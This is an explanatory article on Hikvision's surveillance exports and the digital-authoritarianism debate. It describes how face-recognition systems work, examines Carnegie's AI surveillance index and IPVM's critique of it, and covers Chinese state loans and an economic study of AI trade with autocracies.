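# Hikvision's surveillance exports and the debate over digital authoritarianism

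## What Hikvision sells abroad and which governments buy it

Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology (Hikvision) is a Chinese maker of security cameras and the software that runs them. It is the largest company in its industry, with more than 57,000 employees and customers in over 180 countries, according to Memoori's market-research note *Hikvision 2026 Outlook*. Since 2018 it has sold cameras for AI surveillance, in which software recognises faces, number plates or behaviour, alongside cameras that only record. This has put the company at the centre of a debate about digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology by a government to watch, control or repress its people. Some researchers and officials argue that China is exporting a model of surveillance that strengthens autocrats. Others answer that buyers' own demand and Western vendors matter as much. Both positions depend on what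 firms like Hikvision sell and who buys it, but information on this is patchy, even though Hikvision publishes quarterly results.

The Chinese state founded Hikvision and still controls it. According to *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project (Setiwaldi, 2023), a research institute of China Electronics Technology Corporation (CETC) set up the company in November 2001. CETC is a state-owned group that grew out of military research laboratories. Its subsidiary CETHIK is Hikvision's controlling shareholder, and in 2023 five state-owned corporations together held over 40% of the shares. Hikvision's shares have also traded on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange since 2010, so "state-controlled" is more exact than "state-owned".

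Hikvision's exports became contentious because of its work in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where authorities have interned Uyghurs and other Turkic peoples in camps. Setiwaldi writes that in 2017 Hikvision entered partnerships worth RMB 1.86 billion (about $275 million) with public security authorities in five places there. Under these contracts it designs, supplies and operates camera systems with face recognition, including in camps and mosques. One tender, for Qaraqash County, covered some 35,000 cameras and required 4,835 of them around the county's 967 mosques, or five per mosque. Pierre-Richard Prosper, a lawyer whom Hikvision hired to review its police contracts, told the company that the wording appeared to be "looking at groups" rather than individual criminals, though he did not hold Hikvision responsible. The Uyghur Human Rights Project campaigns on this subject and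 wants comprehensive sanctions, but much of the contract detail comes from IPVM, a surveillance industry research firm, and the news agency AFP reported the Qaraqash tender separately.

Hikvision knows how to build such a system and has built one for a police force that was targeting an ethnic group, though this does not mean that a Hikvision camera in Mexico City does what one in Qaraqash does.

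### One face, from camera to alert

Suppose a man walks into a railway station under a camera that police use for face recognition. The camera takes perhaps 25 pictures a second, and a neural network running on a chip inside it draws a box around every face it finds. The software follows the man's face from picture to picture and keeps one or two sharp, front-facing crops. It has not yet identified him. Detecting faces on the device saves network capacity because the camera can send a small crop for analysis instead of a continuous stream. In older or cheaper installations, the camera sends plain video and a server does all the processing.

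Another network then converts the cropped image into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. No single number corresponds to a recognizable feature such as the distance between the eyes. During training, engineers adjust the network until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and very different ones for pictures of different people. Some cameras compute the template themselves; otherwise a recorder or server does it.

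Next the system compares the man's template with a watchlist, a set of templates the same software made from photographs of people the police are looking for. A common measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between templates *a* and *b*, which is their dot product *a·b* divided by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means that the templates point in the same direction, and lower scores mean less resemblance. If the score passes the operator's chosen threshold, an alert appears on a screen in the control room, typically showing the new crop beside the enrolled photograph, along with the score, place and time. A person then decides whether to send an officer.

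The threshold matters a good deal because the system compares each face with everyone on the watchlist. With invented but reasonable figures of 100,000 faces a day and a watchlist of 5,000 people, it makes 500 million comparisons daily. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, the control room gets 500 false alerts a day. A watchlist of 50 people would produce five. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more of the people on the list.

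Police can use such a system to find a missing child or a protest organiser, so whether it serves ordinary policing or repression depends mostly on whose photographs are on the watchlist. It also depends on whether the system stores the face templates of everyone who passes. If it does, police can later use a new photograph to search for where someone has been, even if that person was not on a watchlist at the time.

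Hikvision can supply most of the equipment in this chain. It makes cameras, including a range called DeepinView, as well as recorders and servers. It also sells software for managing them, and in September 2026 it announced Hik-Connect 7, a cloud-based product with an AI engine named HIKO (Hikvision 2026). Setiwaldi also lists "smart cities and smart policing systems" among the company's products, and reports that Hikvision's documentation for one of its servers, DeepinMind, covered the detection of minority groups and of people with beards. The documentation does not establish whether export versions ever had those functions.

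Hikvision usually supplies only part of a surveillance system. A telecoms company provides the network, the police provide the photographs and identity records, and the command-centre software may come from another vendor. This mix of suppliers is especially common in safe city systems, which are city-wide networks of cameras and sensors feeding a police command centre. Some vendors call them "smart city" systems, and they may combine Chinese and Western products. A Hikvision camera on a lamp post is therefore weak evidence of AI surveillance, since it may only record video even if it is capable of face recognition. Footage from a plain camera, however, may be run through another firm's face-recognition software.

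### The distributors in between

Hikvision contracted directly with the police in Xinjiang, but abroad it mostly sells through other firms. Setiwaldi, drawing on the company's annual report for 2021, counts 2,400 partners in 155 countries and regions. Hikvision also had 66 sales branches and service offices in more than 50 countries, and factories in India, Brazil and the UK. A sale abroad usually has two or three stages. A distributor imports the cameras and holds the stock. An installer, or an integrator that combines equipment from several makers into one system, buys from the distributor, bids for the contract and installs the system. The public record of the sale then lists the integrator, and the maker's name may appear only in a technical annex, if at all.

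In Serbia, private companies buy most of the imported cameras and resell them to local governments, according to a 2024 survey of nine countries by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The same survey found that Moldova's Central Election Commission bought 2,300 surveillance cameras after the 2019 parliamentary elections from Rapid Link, an authorised Hikvision distributor. Hikvision probably made the cameras, but that inference depends on knowing what Rapid Link's business is.

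The firms that resell Hikvision equipment can be very small. In 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic equipment before it can be imported or sold, asked for comments on a proposal to restrict older Hikvision models. Hikvision wrote to its American partners opposing the plan and told them their voice mattered. Among the replies summarised by the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026), an electrical and security contractor reported having $28,000 of Hikvision equipment in stock and earning 100% of its annual revenue from Hikvision products. A distributor reported $200,000 in stock and 20% of revenue. Businesses like these treat police and private buyers alike as customers, and nobody has to report to Hikvision's shareholders which sales went to the police.

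Sometimes the way a camera is sold also hides its maker from the buyer. Two American distributors, Resideo and ADI, marketed home cameras from Hikvision and its Chinese rival Dahua with misleading labelling, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's 2026 settlement announcement, *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI*. The two firms agreed to stop selling both brands in Nebraska.

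For 2025, Hikvision (2026) reported revenue of RMB 92.51 billion (about $12.95 billion), of which RMB 27.22 billion ($3.81 billion), or 29.42%, came from its main business in overseas markets. The results announcement does not break down the overseas figure by country or separate foreign governments from private buyers, so claims about Hikvision's sales to governments have to rely on other sources. The overseas figure also includes products other than cameras. The company describes access control, alarms and commercial displays as fast-growing lines.

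### Which governments have bought

One alternative is to look for the devices themselves. In October 2021 Top10VPN, a British website that reviews network services, used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to look for Hikvision and Dahua equipment outside China. It found 4.8 million Hikvision camera networks and 1.5 million Dahua ones. Setiwaldi reproduces the figures for 25 countries, most of which fall into these groups:

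| Region | Hikvision camera networks found |
| --- | --- |
| Asia | Vietnam 671,828; India 180,883; South Korea 179,566; Thailand 140,502; Malaysia 99,861 |
| North America, excluding Mexico | United States 607,859; Canada 89,429 |
| Latin America | Mexico 260,719; Brazil 186,129; Argentina 85,940; Uruguay 67,539; Colombia 54,197 |
| Europe | United Kingdom 254,529; Romania 146,646; Italy 130,603; Russia 95,996; Ukraine 76,507 |
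| Africa | No country among the 25 |

Vietnam, a one-party state, is first on the list, but the next six countries, from the United States down to South Korea, all hold competitive elections. The order would be quite different if Hikvision simply exported more to more autocratic countries. Uruguay, one of the most democratic countries in Latin America, had roughly one detected network for every 50 inhabitants, compared with about one for every 550 in the United States.

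These numbers understate how many cameras are in use, because each network may run several or even dozens of cameras and Shodan detects only some network configurations. Hikvision had supplied 1.2 million cameras to British organisations by June 2018, nearly five times the number of networks the scan found in the UK three years later. Differences between countries may also reflect how internet providers configure their connections, which could account for part of Uruguay's total and some of Africa's absence. The main limitation is that the scan doesn't distinguish government users from private ones. The same data show Hikvision equipment in 188 countries, more than the 155 countries and regions where the company reports having partners. Resale across borders and different ways of counting territories may explain some of the difference.

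Contracts show what governments bought, and the detail is best where the law lets outsiders request it. In the UK, the campaign group Big Brother Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to public bodies and found by July 2022 that 73% of councils used cameras from Hikvision or Dahua. Setiwaldi also reports the cameras in government departments in Australia and police stations in Germany. The briefing gives only scan totals for Vietnam, Mexico and Brazil, and RFE/RL's survey covered only Europe and the Caucasus. Neither work therefore shows what police forces in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia have bought from Hikvision, and this lack of data is not evidence that the purchases were small.

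Serbia is the best-known European case, and it shows how easily one firm's sales can be mistaken for another's. RFE/RL reported in 2023 that more than 40 Serbian municipalities and cities, almost a third of the country's local governments, had video surveillance and traffic monitoring systems from Dahua, Hikvision or another Chinese manufacturer. Macchina Security, a Belgrade firm that imports Chinese technology, sold them the systems over about five years for roughly $32 million, or about $800,000 per local government. Of the 42 local governments that responded about their purchases, 10 had bought cameras with face recognition.

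The $32 million covers several makers, and Hikvision's share is unknown. The municipalities appear to have bought more from Dahua than from any other company. Huawei, not Hikvision, supplied the face-recognition cameras in Belgrade, which are Serbia's most controversial surveillance system. The country has more than 1,000 such cameras. RFE/RL also found in 2022 that Serbian officials were using Chinese technology to track activists and protesters, the kind of use that worries critics most. That finding concerns Chinese equipment in general and does not link Hikvision's cameras to the tracking.

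A contract in neighbouring Bulgaria has had smaller political consequences, but Hikvision's role as supplier is much clearer. In 2018 a consortium won a $45 million public contract to provide Hikvision cameras and related technology for public transport in Sofia, the capital. The system, planned to include 4,300 cameras on buses, trams and trolleybuses, started work in 2020. That comes to about $10,500 per camera. The interior ministry of Republika Srpska, the Serb entity in Bosnia-Herzegovina, paid about $340 each for 139 Dahua cameras in 2023. Prices for different models are not strictly comparable, but a thirtyfold gap suggests that most of Sofia's money went on recorders, software, connections and labour, and much of that may have stayed with the consortium. A contract's headline value is therefore a poor measure of what Hikvision earned from it. RFE/RL mentions no AI functions in the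 Sofia system. Privacy activists objected in 2023 that hackers or organised criminals might gain access to the video.

Elsewhere in the survey, the police are the main customers. Georgia's police operate at least 7,379 cameras, nearly all of them made by Dahua, Hikvision or another Chinese manufacturer. Hungary's riot police and several local administrations there use Hikvision cameras. Moldova's prison service bought more than 800 cameras from Hikvision and Dahua between 2018 and 2023. Hikvision cameras were also found at the Romanian base in Deveselu that houses a NATO missile-defence system, a purchase that is hard to see as importing an authoritarian model. RFE/RL attributes the region's purchases to price, saying that governments short of money turn to affordable, state-subsidised manufacturers.

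### Where the restrictions push the trade

Western governments have acted against Hikvision mainly on national security grounds, fearing that outsiders could access the video. In January 2024 Ukraine's security service said that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras in Kyiv before a missile strike, and an unnamed Ukrainian official told RFE/RL that one of them was a Hikvision model. Canada has gone furthest. In June 2025 it ordered Hikvision's Canadian subsidiary to close and banned government bodies from buying or using the company's products, as SecurityWeek's *Canada Gives Hikvision the Boot on National Security Grounds* reported. Hikvision called the allegations unfounded, and the subsidiary said in Hikvision's *Public Statement* that it was seeking judicial review.

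The United States stopped approving new Hikvision models in 2022 but let older ones stay on sale. In October 2025 the FCC voted to block new devices containing parts from the companies on its security list, and Hikvision challenged the decision in court that December, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). The rule on parts took effect on 13 October 2026 and was first applied to two devices with chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026). On 26 June 2026 the FCC also extended its ban to the import and marketing of older models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC* gives the starting date as 16 July. For Hikvision, the ban on older models applies only to certain uses, such as public safety and government buildings. The FCC suspended the part on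 critical infrastructure until it can define the term, and owners may keep the cameras they have.

The trade magazine article *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (Security Today, 2026) reported on 2 December that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying video surveillance cameras to the US market. The article adds that the company is "not necessarily leaving the U.S. security marketplace", so the step is narrower than the closure Canada ordered. Europe remains more open. RFE/RL noted in 2024 that no comparable ban existed there, and Hikvision (2026) announced in July that a DeepinView camera series had gained certification under the EU's cybersecurity scheme. The scheme tests a product's resistance to attack and does not cover how buyers use it.

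None of these measures limits what Hikvision may sell to a third country. In 2025 its overseas revenue rose while its total revenue grew by only 0.01%, so its domestic revenue must have fallen slightly. Hikvision singled out emerging markets for "sustained, robust growth", but it published no regional figures, and the year ended before the latest American measures, so the size of the shift toward those markets can only be guessed. The direction is easier to predict, because the United States had the second-largest number of detected Hikvision networks in 2021. As sales there fall, emerging markets will make up a larger share of the company's exports even if they buy no more cameras than before.

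## How Carnegie's index counted AI surveillance, and what it missed

Hikvision's accounts do not separate government from private buyers, and an internet scan does not show whether a camera belongs to the police or a shop. Another approach is to search the public record country by country, as Steven Feldstein did for 176 countries in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019). The paper, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, introduced the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index. The index is probably the most widely quoted count in this debate, and people often cite it for claims it was not designed to support.

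### A yes or a no for each country

Feldstein was the project's only full-time researcher, and volunteers helped him. He read news articles, company documents, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, most of them from 2017 to 2019, and sorted them into three tiers. The first held major international newspapers and magazines such as the *Financial Times*, and the second held leading national media. The third held blog posts and other weaker material, which he used only when several sources agreed. He doesn't say which tier he put companies' own marketing in.

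For each country, the index records with a yes or no whether the government was using safe city systems, facial recognition or smart policing, meaning software that combines arrest records, locations and other data to guide investigations or predict crime. Further columns record whether Chinese or American technology was present, and the last lists "key companies". The index leaves out cloud computing and automated border gates, which it classes as enabling technologies.

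A yes in any of the index's three categories means that Feldstein found credible public evidence that a government had at least one system of that kind. The index does not measure scale. Denmark and China both have a yes in all three categories, although few people would call their surveillance comparable. Feldstein chose this design, arguing that so little was known about actual use that any score would mostly reflect the researcher's bias. The index also does not separate lawful surveillance from abuse.

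### The 2019 figures

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 75 of the 176 countries, or 43%. Facial recognition was the most common type, in 64 countries, followed by safe city systems in 56 and smart policing in 52 (53 elsewhere in the paper). Chinese companies, chiefly Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE, supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. The largest supplier from outside China was the Japanese company NEC, with 14. American firms supplied 32 countries, led by IBM with 11. Since 63 and 32 add up to 95, at least 20 of the 75 countries must have used both Chinese and American technology.

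Of the 63 countries with Chinese suppliers, 36 had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Feldstein counted 86 members in the initiative, so Chinese suppliers were present in 42% of member countries and roughly 30% of the others, a noticeable but not huge difference.

The paper also describes a rapid spread. In 2018 the American organisation Freedom House had identified 18 countries, out of 65 it examined, with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. A year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Much of the increase probably reflects a more thorough search, though some was surely new buying. The two figures come from different researchers using different methods, and city-wide camera networks take a long time to tender and install.

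Feldstein averaged three democracy ratings into one score and divided countries into four types. People were most surprised by his finding that 51% of liberal democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections for the top office. The rate was 41% for both types in between, electoral democracies and electoral autocracies. In the table below, the first column is calculated from the percentages, and its four numbers add up to the expected total of 176. The second and last columns come from counting the rows of the paper's appendix.

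| Type of political system | Countries examined | With AI surveillance | Share | Hikvision named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal democracies | 39 | 20 | 51% | 6 |
| Electoral democracies | 61 | 25 | 41% | 2 |
| Electoral autocracies | 49 | 20 | 41% | 5 |
| Closed autocracies | 27 | 10 | 37% | 2 |

Feldstein inferred from these shares that regime type is a "poor predictor" of which countries adopt AI surveillance. That inference is reasonable, but the shares don't support the stronger claim that democracies are the most eager buyers. Counting four more closed autocracies as adopters would have closed the gap between the top and bottom rows. Feldstein excluded eight countries where he had only anecdotal evidence, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan. Liberal democracies also tend to have a freer press and more open public contracting, so a researcher who relies on published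 sources will find more evidence of AI surveillance there even if actual use is the same.

Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance. Feldstein argues that governments that take security seriously, and can pay for it, want the latest tools. Country size may also explain part of the pattern. The biggest spenders are mostly large or rich countries with many cities and police forces, and the index counted a country as having AI surveillance if a single system was documented anywhere in it.

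### Hikvision's fifteen countries

The appendix lists Hikvision in 15 countries. Six are liberal democracies (Australia, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and two are electoral democracies (India and Ukraine). Five are electoral autocracies (Armenia, Myanmar, Iran, Zambia and Zimbabwe) and two are closed autocracies (Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates).

Hikvision appears in eight of the index's 45 democracies (18%) and seven of its 30 autocracies (23%). If it appeared in three more democracies, their share would be the higher one. With numbers this small, the count gives no real support to the idea that Hikvision favours or avoids autocracies.

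It is also hard to tell what Hikvision did in each country. Iran is the only one of the 15 where it is the sole company listed, and Huawei appears beside it in nine of the others. The entry for the United Arab Emirates lists Hikvision with Huawei, NEC, IBM, the British arms maker BAE and the video-analysis company BriefCam. It doesn't show which firms supplied the cameras or the facial recognition software, or whether they worked on the same system. Hikvision may have supplied AI cameras there, or ordinary ones that fed another company's software.

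Carnegie's index covers ten Latin American countries and lists Hikvision in none of them, though it lists Dahua in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Yet in Top10VPN's 2021 scan, *Global Locations of Hikvision & Dahua Surveillance Cameras*, Mexico and Brazil had the third and fifth most Hikvision networks outside China. Vietnam, which had the most, is not among the index's 75 countries. The scan shows that Hikvision's absence from an index entry is very weak evidence that the company was absent from the country. It cannot show that the index is wrong about government use in Mexico or Vietnam, because it includes private owners and does not register AI functions.

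### IPVM's objections

The research firm IPVM, in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, checked the sources behind the index and found that some described ordinary cameras. Two were 2009 case studies by the camera maker Axis, about projects in China and South Korea that used what IPVM called very old and simple models. Feldstein's paper dates its oldest sources to 2012. In a third case study, from Argentina in 2013, Axis had supplied only basic cameras, though another company added number-plate recognition. Feldstein's paper also named Pelco, another camera maker, as a key company in the United States. Its two sources for this were an article about a press release announcing a partnership with IBM and a market report that IPVM considered dubious.

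Canada's sources had a different problem, because one was about a city that used sensors to detect water leaks and another was about face recognition in shopping malls. Feldstein replied that he had filed the first under "smart city", a label that did not count towards the index unless a source also described a safe city system. He has a point, since Canada's entry is not marked yes for safe cities. He renamed the label to make this clearer. He agreed that the mall article was a mistake and removed it from his database.

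IPVM's second complaint was that the "key companies" column often omitted important companies. China's entry listed Axis, which had a negligible presence there, but not Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition firm that did 95% of its business in the country. The US entry omitted BriefCam, which IPVM described as by far the most common AI service among US police departments. SenseTime, another large Chinese face-recognition company, appeared only under Mongolia.

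Feldstein thanked IPVM for pointing out the Axis material, said he had updated the index and promised to include the changes in future public versions. The paper's appendix still names Axis in Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea, and Pelco in the United States, so anyone who takes company names from it repeats the errors. The total of 75 countries is less affected, because most of these errors are about who supplied a system, not whether one existed. Argentina's entry, for example, would still list Dahua, Huawei, NEC and ZTE without Axis.

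### Why Huawei comes out so far ahead

IPVM's criticism of the supplier ranking bears most directly on Hikvision. Feldstein called Huawei the world's leading vendor of advanced surveillance systems "by a huge factor", supplying 50 countries, while Hikvision supplied just one more country than NEC. According to IPVM, this was largely because Huawei and IBM had documented their city projects better. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its product range and was selling AI cameras in virtually every country. An American online shop stocked the same face-recognition model that Hikvision had installed in Xinjiang. In 2018 the company took its AI products on a tour of 71 cities in 20 European countries, and it also held events in ten South African cities and in Dubai.

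Feldstein answered that he had a different aim, which was to document government use at scale. He wrote that "several standalone cameras purchased by a police department doesn't tell much", and contrasted these with a thousand face-recognition cameras in a capital city, linked to an operations centre. He also counted systems that didn't involve cameras, such as policing software.

This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. A sales tour shows that Hikvision was looking for customers, and a camera listed in an online shop may end up monitoring a car park. IPVM's evidence shows that the product was available, not that police used it. But the appeal to scale is hard to reconcile with an index that does not measure scale. If Feldstein set a minimum size for a system to count, he did not publish it, so others cannot check which Hikvision projects fell below it.

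His reply also does not address the problem of documentation. Huawei often builds and supports a whole safe city system, and it publishes case studies about the results. Hikvision sells mostly through distributors and integrators, so newspapers and contract notices are much less likely to name it. Feldstein had warned in the paper itself that some firms advertise their surveillance work and others hide it. He was also cautious about Huawei's publicity. The company reportedly listed 90 countries for its smart-city technology in 2018, but he credited it with AI surveillance in 50. That caution could not make up for the missing records on Hikvision, so the ratio of 50 to 15 is a poor guide to the two firms' relative importance. The weakness also extends beyond the index, since economists later used its sources to build a database of AI trade.

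### The 2022 update and what came after it

Feldstein (2022) updated the index in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which found AI or "big data" surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, or 54%, using sources up to March 2022. The number of countries with facial recognition in public places had risen to 78, with safe city systems to 64, and with smart policing to 69. A new category, social media surveillance, covered 38 countries. Feldstein also relabelled the company column "frequently mentioned companies", which more accurately describes what a search of published sources can produce.

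The rise from 75 to 97 is an imperfect measure of growth because the definition had become broader and sources dating back to 2012 kept accumulating. But all three original categories grew, so the new category cannot explain the whole increase.

Comparisons between political systems are harder still. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reported that 52 of the 97 countries were democracies by June 2022. That is 54%, down from 60% in the 2019 appendix, but Feldstein had meanwhile switched to a classification by V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems. Six countries that the 2019 paper called electoral democracies, including India and Serbia, were now classified as electoral autocracies, while Armenia had moved the other way. Reversing those seven changes would raise the share of democracies to about 59%. The labels can be arbitrary. On Hikvision's list, India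 and Armenia swap sides, so the split is still eight to seven if the other 13 countries keep their classifications.

A figure in the same essay slightly complicates the claim about regime type. Feldstein found AI surveillance in 44 of 67 "swing states" (66%), partly open countries between firm democracy and firm autocracy, compared with 47% of all other countries. Part of the difference arises because he left countries with fewer than two million people out of this group, and they are less likely to have such systems. But demand may be strongest in the middle of the range, which a comparison of the two extremes would not show.

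The 2022 version appears to be the latest. Carnegie's map page, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still showed the 2019 data in February 2026, which helps explain why people still cite the figure of 75 countries.

No newer count has directly replaced the index. The closest is *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape* by Recorded Future, a commercial security firm. It uses data from 2024 to 2026 to grade 193 countries on their surveillance capabilities, record of abuse and strength of oversight. It rates 31 countries as high or very high risk. Another 58 have moderate or advanced capabilities but generally use them lawfully or under strong oversight, while 55 have less advanced tools but frequently use them against dissenters. The index's yes-or-no entries cannot show these differences. But the firm is mainly concerned with the danger to business travellers, and its grades cover spyware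 and phone interception as well as cameras, so they cannot be used to update Feldstein's figures for AI surveillance. Newer work on cameras in public places is regional. One example is a 2026 study of 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. The study names both Huawei and Hikvision as suppliers, according to Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. Two of the 11, Mozambique and Senegal, were not among Feldstein's 75 countries in 2019.

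## The argument that China exports a surveillance model

The strongest version of the argument that China exports a surveillance model begins with Chinese police forces, whose orders for tools to control unrest gave Chinese firms the money and data to become leaders in face recognition. In this account, China's government now helps these firms sell abroad, with loans from state banks. The most eager buyers are autocracies and weak democracies, especially when they face protests. The equipment helps their rulers stay in power, which leads to more governments like China's.

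The argument that China exports a surveillance model combines three claims that need different evidence: China's government promotes the sales, Chinese supply goes disproportionately to autocrats, and the technology then helps them stay in power. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a Chinese state bank could finance cameras for a healthy democracy, and an autocrat could buy cameras that do nothing to prolong the regime.

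Policy researchers commonly claim that China promotes its surveillance model abroad. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as encouraging African countries to adopt smart city systems. Jili's *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* dates the effort to 2015, when Chinese officials began promoting the Digital Silk Road, a technology programme attached to the Belt and Road Initiative. Both use Huawei as their main example.

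The claim about autocrats rests mostly on *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a trade study by four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They suggest that the technology may also help keep its buyers in power. Three of them, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, put it more strongly in *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They wrote that China's integration with the developing world "appears to be doing precisely the opposite" of spreading democracy. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) makes a similar case for Africa, saying that tyranny increasingly arrives there as software bought on credit.

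### Loans that pay for safe city systems

Much of the recent evidence on promotion comes from the March 2026 study of 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS). It found that their governments had spent at least $2 billion on systems for recognising faces and tracking cars, mostly from Chinese companies. According to the press release in Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, Nigeria had spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The true total is higher, because the researchers had no figures for two countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. The published totals combine all suppliers, so they don't show how much went to Hikvision.

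Mauritius doesn't fit the argument very well. It spends roughly $350 on surveillance for each of its about 1.3 million people, compared with about $2 per person in Nigeria, yet its voters have repeatedly voted governments out.

Soft loans let governments with small budgets afford such systems. A government typically agrees a contract with a Chinese firm and asks a Chinese state bank for the money. The bank lends on easier terms than the market's, provided the government spends the loan on Chinese equipment and services. The firm builds the system, and the government repays the bank over many years. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports an illustration from the IDS researchers in which China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, lends $250 million for Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The researchers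 are describing a typical package rather than a particular contract, and they don't say how the money is split between Hikvision and the other firms.

The cheap credit can be valuable, but the condition reduces its value. Suppose, using invented rates, that the $250 million loan runs for 20 years at 2% interest and a commercial lender would charge 8%. The government would repay about $15 million a year instead of $25 million, a saving worth roughly $100 million today. But if an open tender would have bought the same system for $200 million, the government overpays the suppliers by $50 million, which is half of that saving.

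Critics of Zambia's safe city project made a complaint of this kind, asking the home affairs ministry why it had chosen ZTE when, they claimed, other bidders had lower costs. The ministry cancelled the contract in September 2013 over corruption accusations, but new financing revived the project in 2016, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*. Zambia also borrowed $78.6 million for the project from Citibank's UK branch in 2017, so not all the money came from China.

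Such loans are good evidence that the Chinese state helps its companies sell surveillance systems, but weaker evidence that it is promoting a way of governing, since an export bank has commercial reasons to lend and would finance a railway on similar terms. Beraja and colleagues also found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Their measure covers aid of every kind, so particular safe city systems may still depend on Chinese credit. They add that they could not test with their data whether China subsidises AI exports to autocracies as part of its foreign policy.

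### Harm and legal safeguards in the 11 countries

Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the IDS study, said in an interview (Global Issues' *AI*, 2026) that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use face recognition and other AI surveillance to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. Mozambique's authorities have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong. Wakabi also described activists and journalists staying away from protests for fear of later arrest.

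The press release makes a more limited claim about Zimbabwe, that government critics "fear" such targeting. Fear alone can keep people off the streets, but it does not show how the police use the system. Camera locations in Mozambique are also ambiguous evidence unless they are compared with crime and population in the same districts.

The evidence on safeguards is firmer because researchers can read the laws. Wakabi said that none of the 11 countries has a legal framework that can balance security with human rights. Almost all lack specific laws on public cameras, face recognition or AI, and the study found no independent oversight bodies or strong means of redress, according to Biometric Update. People outside the security services may therefore be unable to find out whose photographs are on a watchlist. The study recommends requiring judges to authorise some kinds of monitoring and limiting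 how long suppliers may keep data.

IDS found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced crime or terrorism. That undermines the official case for buying them, though it may partly reflect a lack of good evaluations. The study can document abuse and weak laws, but because it doesn't compare these governments with similar ones that lack Chinese cameras, it cannot show how much repression would have happened anyway.

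### Whether Chinese supply favours autocrats

Beraja and his co-authors looked for a global pattern in AI trade. They started with the 1,300 sources behind the AIGS Index and confirmed that 313 of them described AI trade deals. They then searched the websites and news coverage of every firm in Feldstein's report, and added surveillance AI companies from a financial database. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year of each deal, and research assistants checked the entries. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones.

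The main sample, limited to the 100 largest economies, has 1,488 deals. China made 238 of them with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57. The economists count sales to companies as well as to governments, because private firms often buy on a government's behalf. They call the product facial recognition AI, but the category seems broader, since one of their examples is an Israeli "digital intelligence" product that helped Brazil's police seize a drug smuggler's assets.

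A simple count of customers could mislead, since countries trade with China for many reasons that have nothing to do with politics. The economists therefore compared AI with other frontier technologies, including robotics and genomics, using 16 categories of UN trade data. For each exporter they estimated an equation of this form:

*link* = β₀ + β₁ × *autocracy* + β₂ × *AI* + β₃ × (*autocracy* × *AI*) + controls

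Here *link* is 1 if the exporter sells a given technology to a given country and 0 if it doesn't. *Autocracy* is 1 for autocracies and weak democracies, which score below 7 on the Polity scale of democracy, and *AI* is 1 for surveillance AI. The controls include the buyer's GDP and its distance from the exporter. The important number is β₃, which is the gap between the two groups of countries in buying AI minus the same gap for other technologies.

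For China, β₃ is 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103. Being an autocracy or weak democracy therefore raises the likelihood of an AI link with China by about 22 percentage points relative to other technologies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. For the United States, β₃ is about zero (−0.015, with a standard error of 0.077). In a regression that pools the two exporters, the difference between them is 0.324, more than three times its standard error.

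Yet China's AI links are split almost evenly between mature democracies and the rest. The 100 countries are too, with 48 mature democracies and 52 others, so the raw count of Chinese customers shows little or no favouritism. The tilt appears once the economists allow for the fact that autocracies and weak democracies have smaller economies and generally buy less. The average number of deals per importing country makes this easier to see:

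| Supplier | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Based on these averages, China accounts for about 9% of AI deals in mature democracies and 26% in autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 13% and 9% for the United States. So China sells to both kinds of country, but it is a much more important supplier to the less democratic ones. This is compatible with Feldstein's finding that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption, because that finding covered suppliers from every country.

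One weakness of the comparison with other technologies is that customs officials record trade in those technologies, while data on the AI deals come mostly from announcements and news reports. China also sells at least something in most of the customs categories to nearly every country, so a yes-or-no measure of trade can show little difference between regime types. The economists acknowledge the comparability problem and get similar results when they use the number of deals instead.

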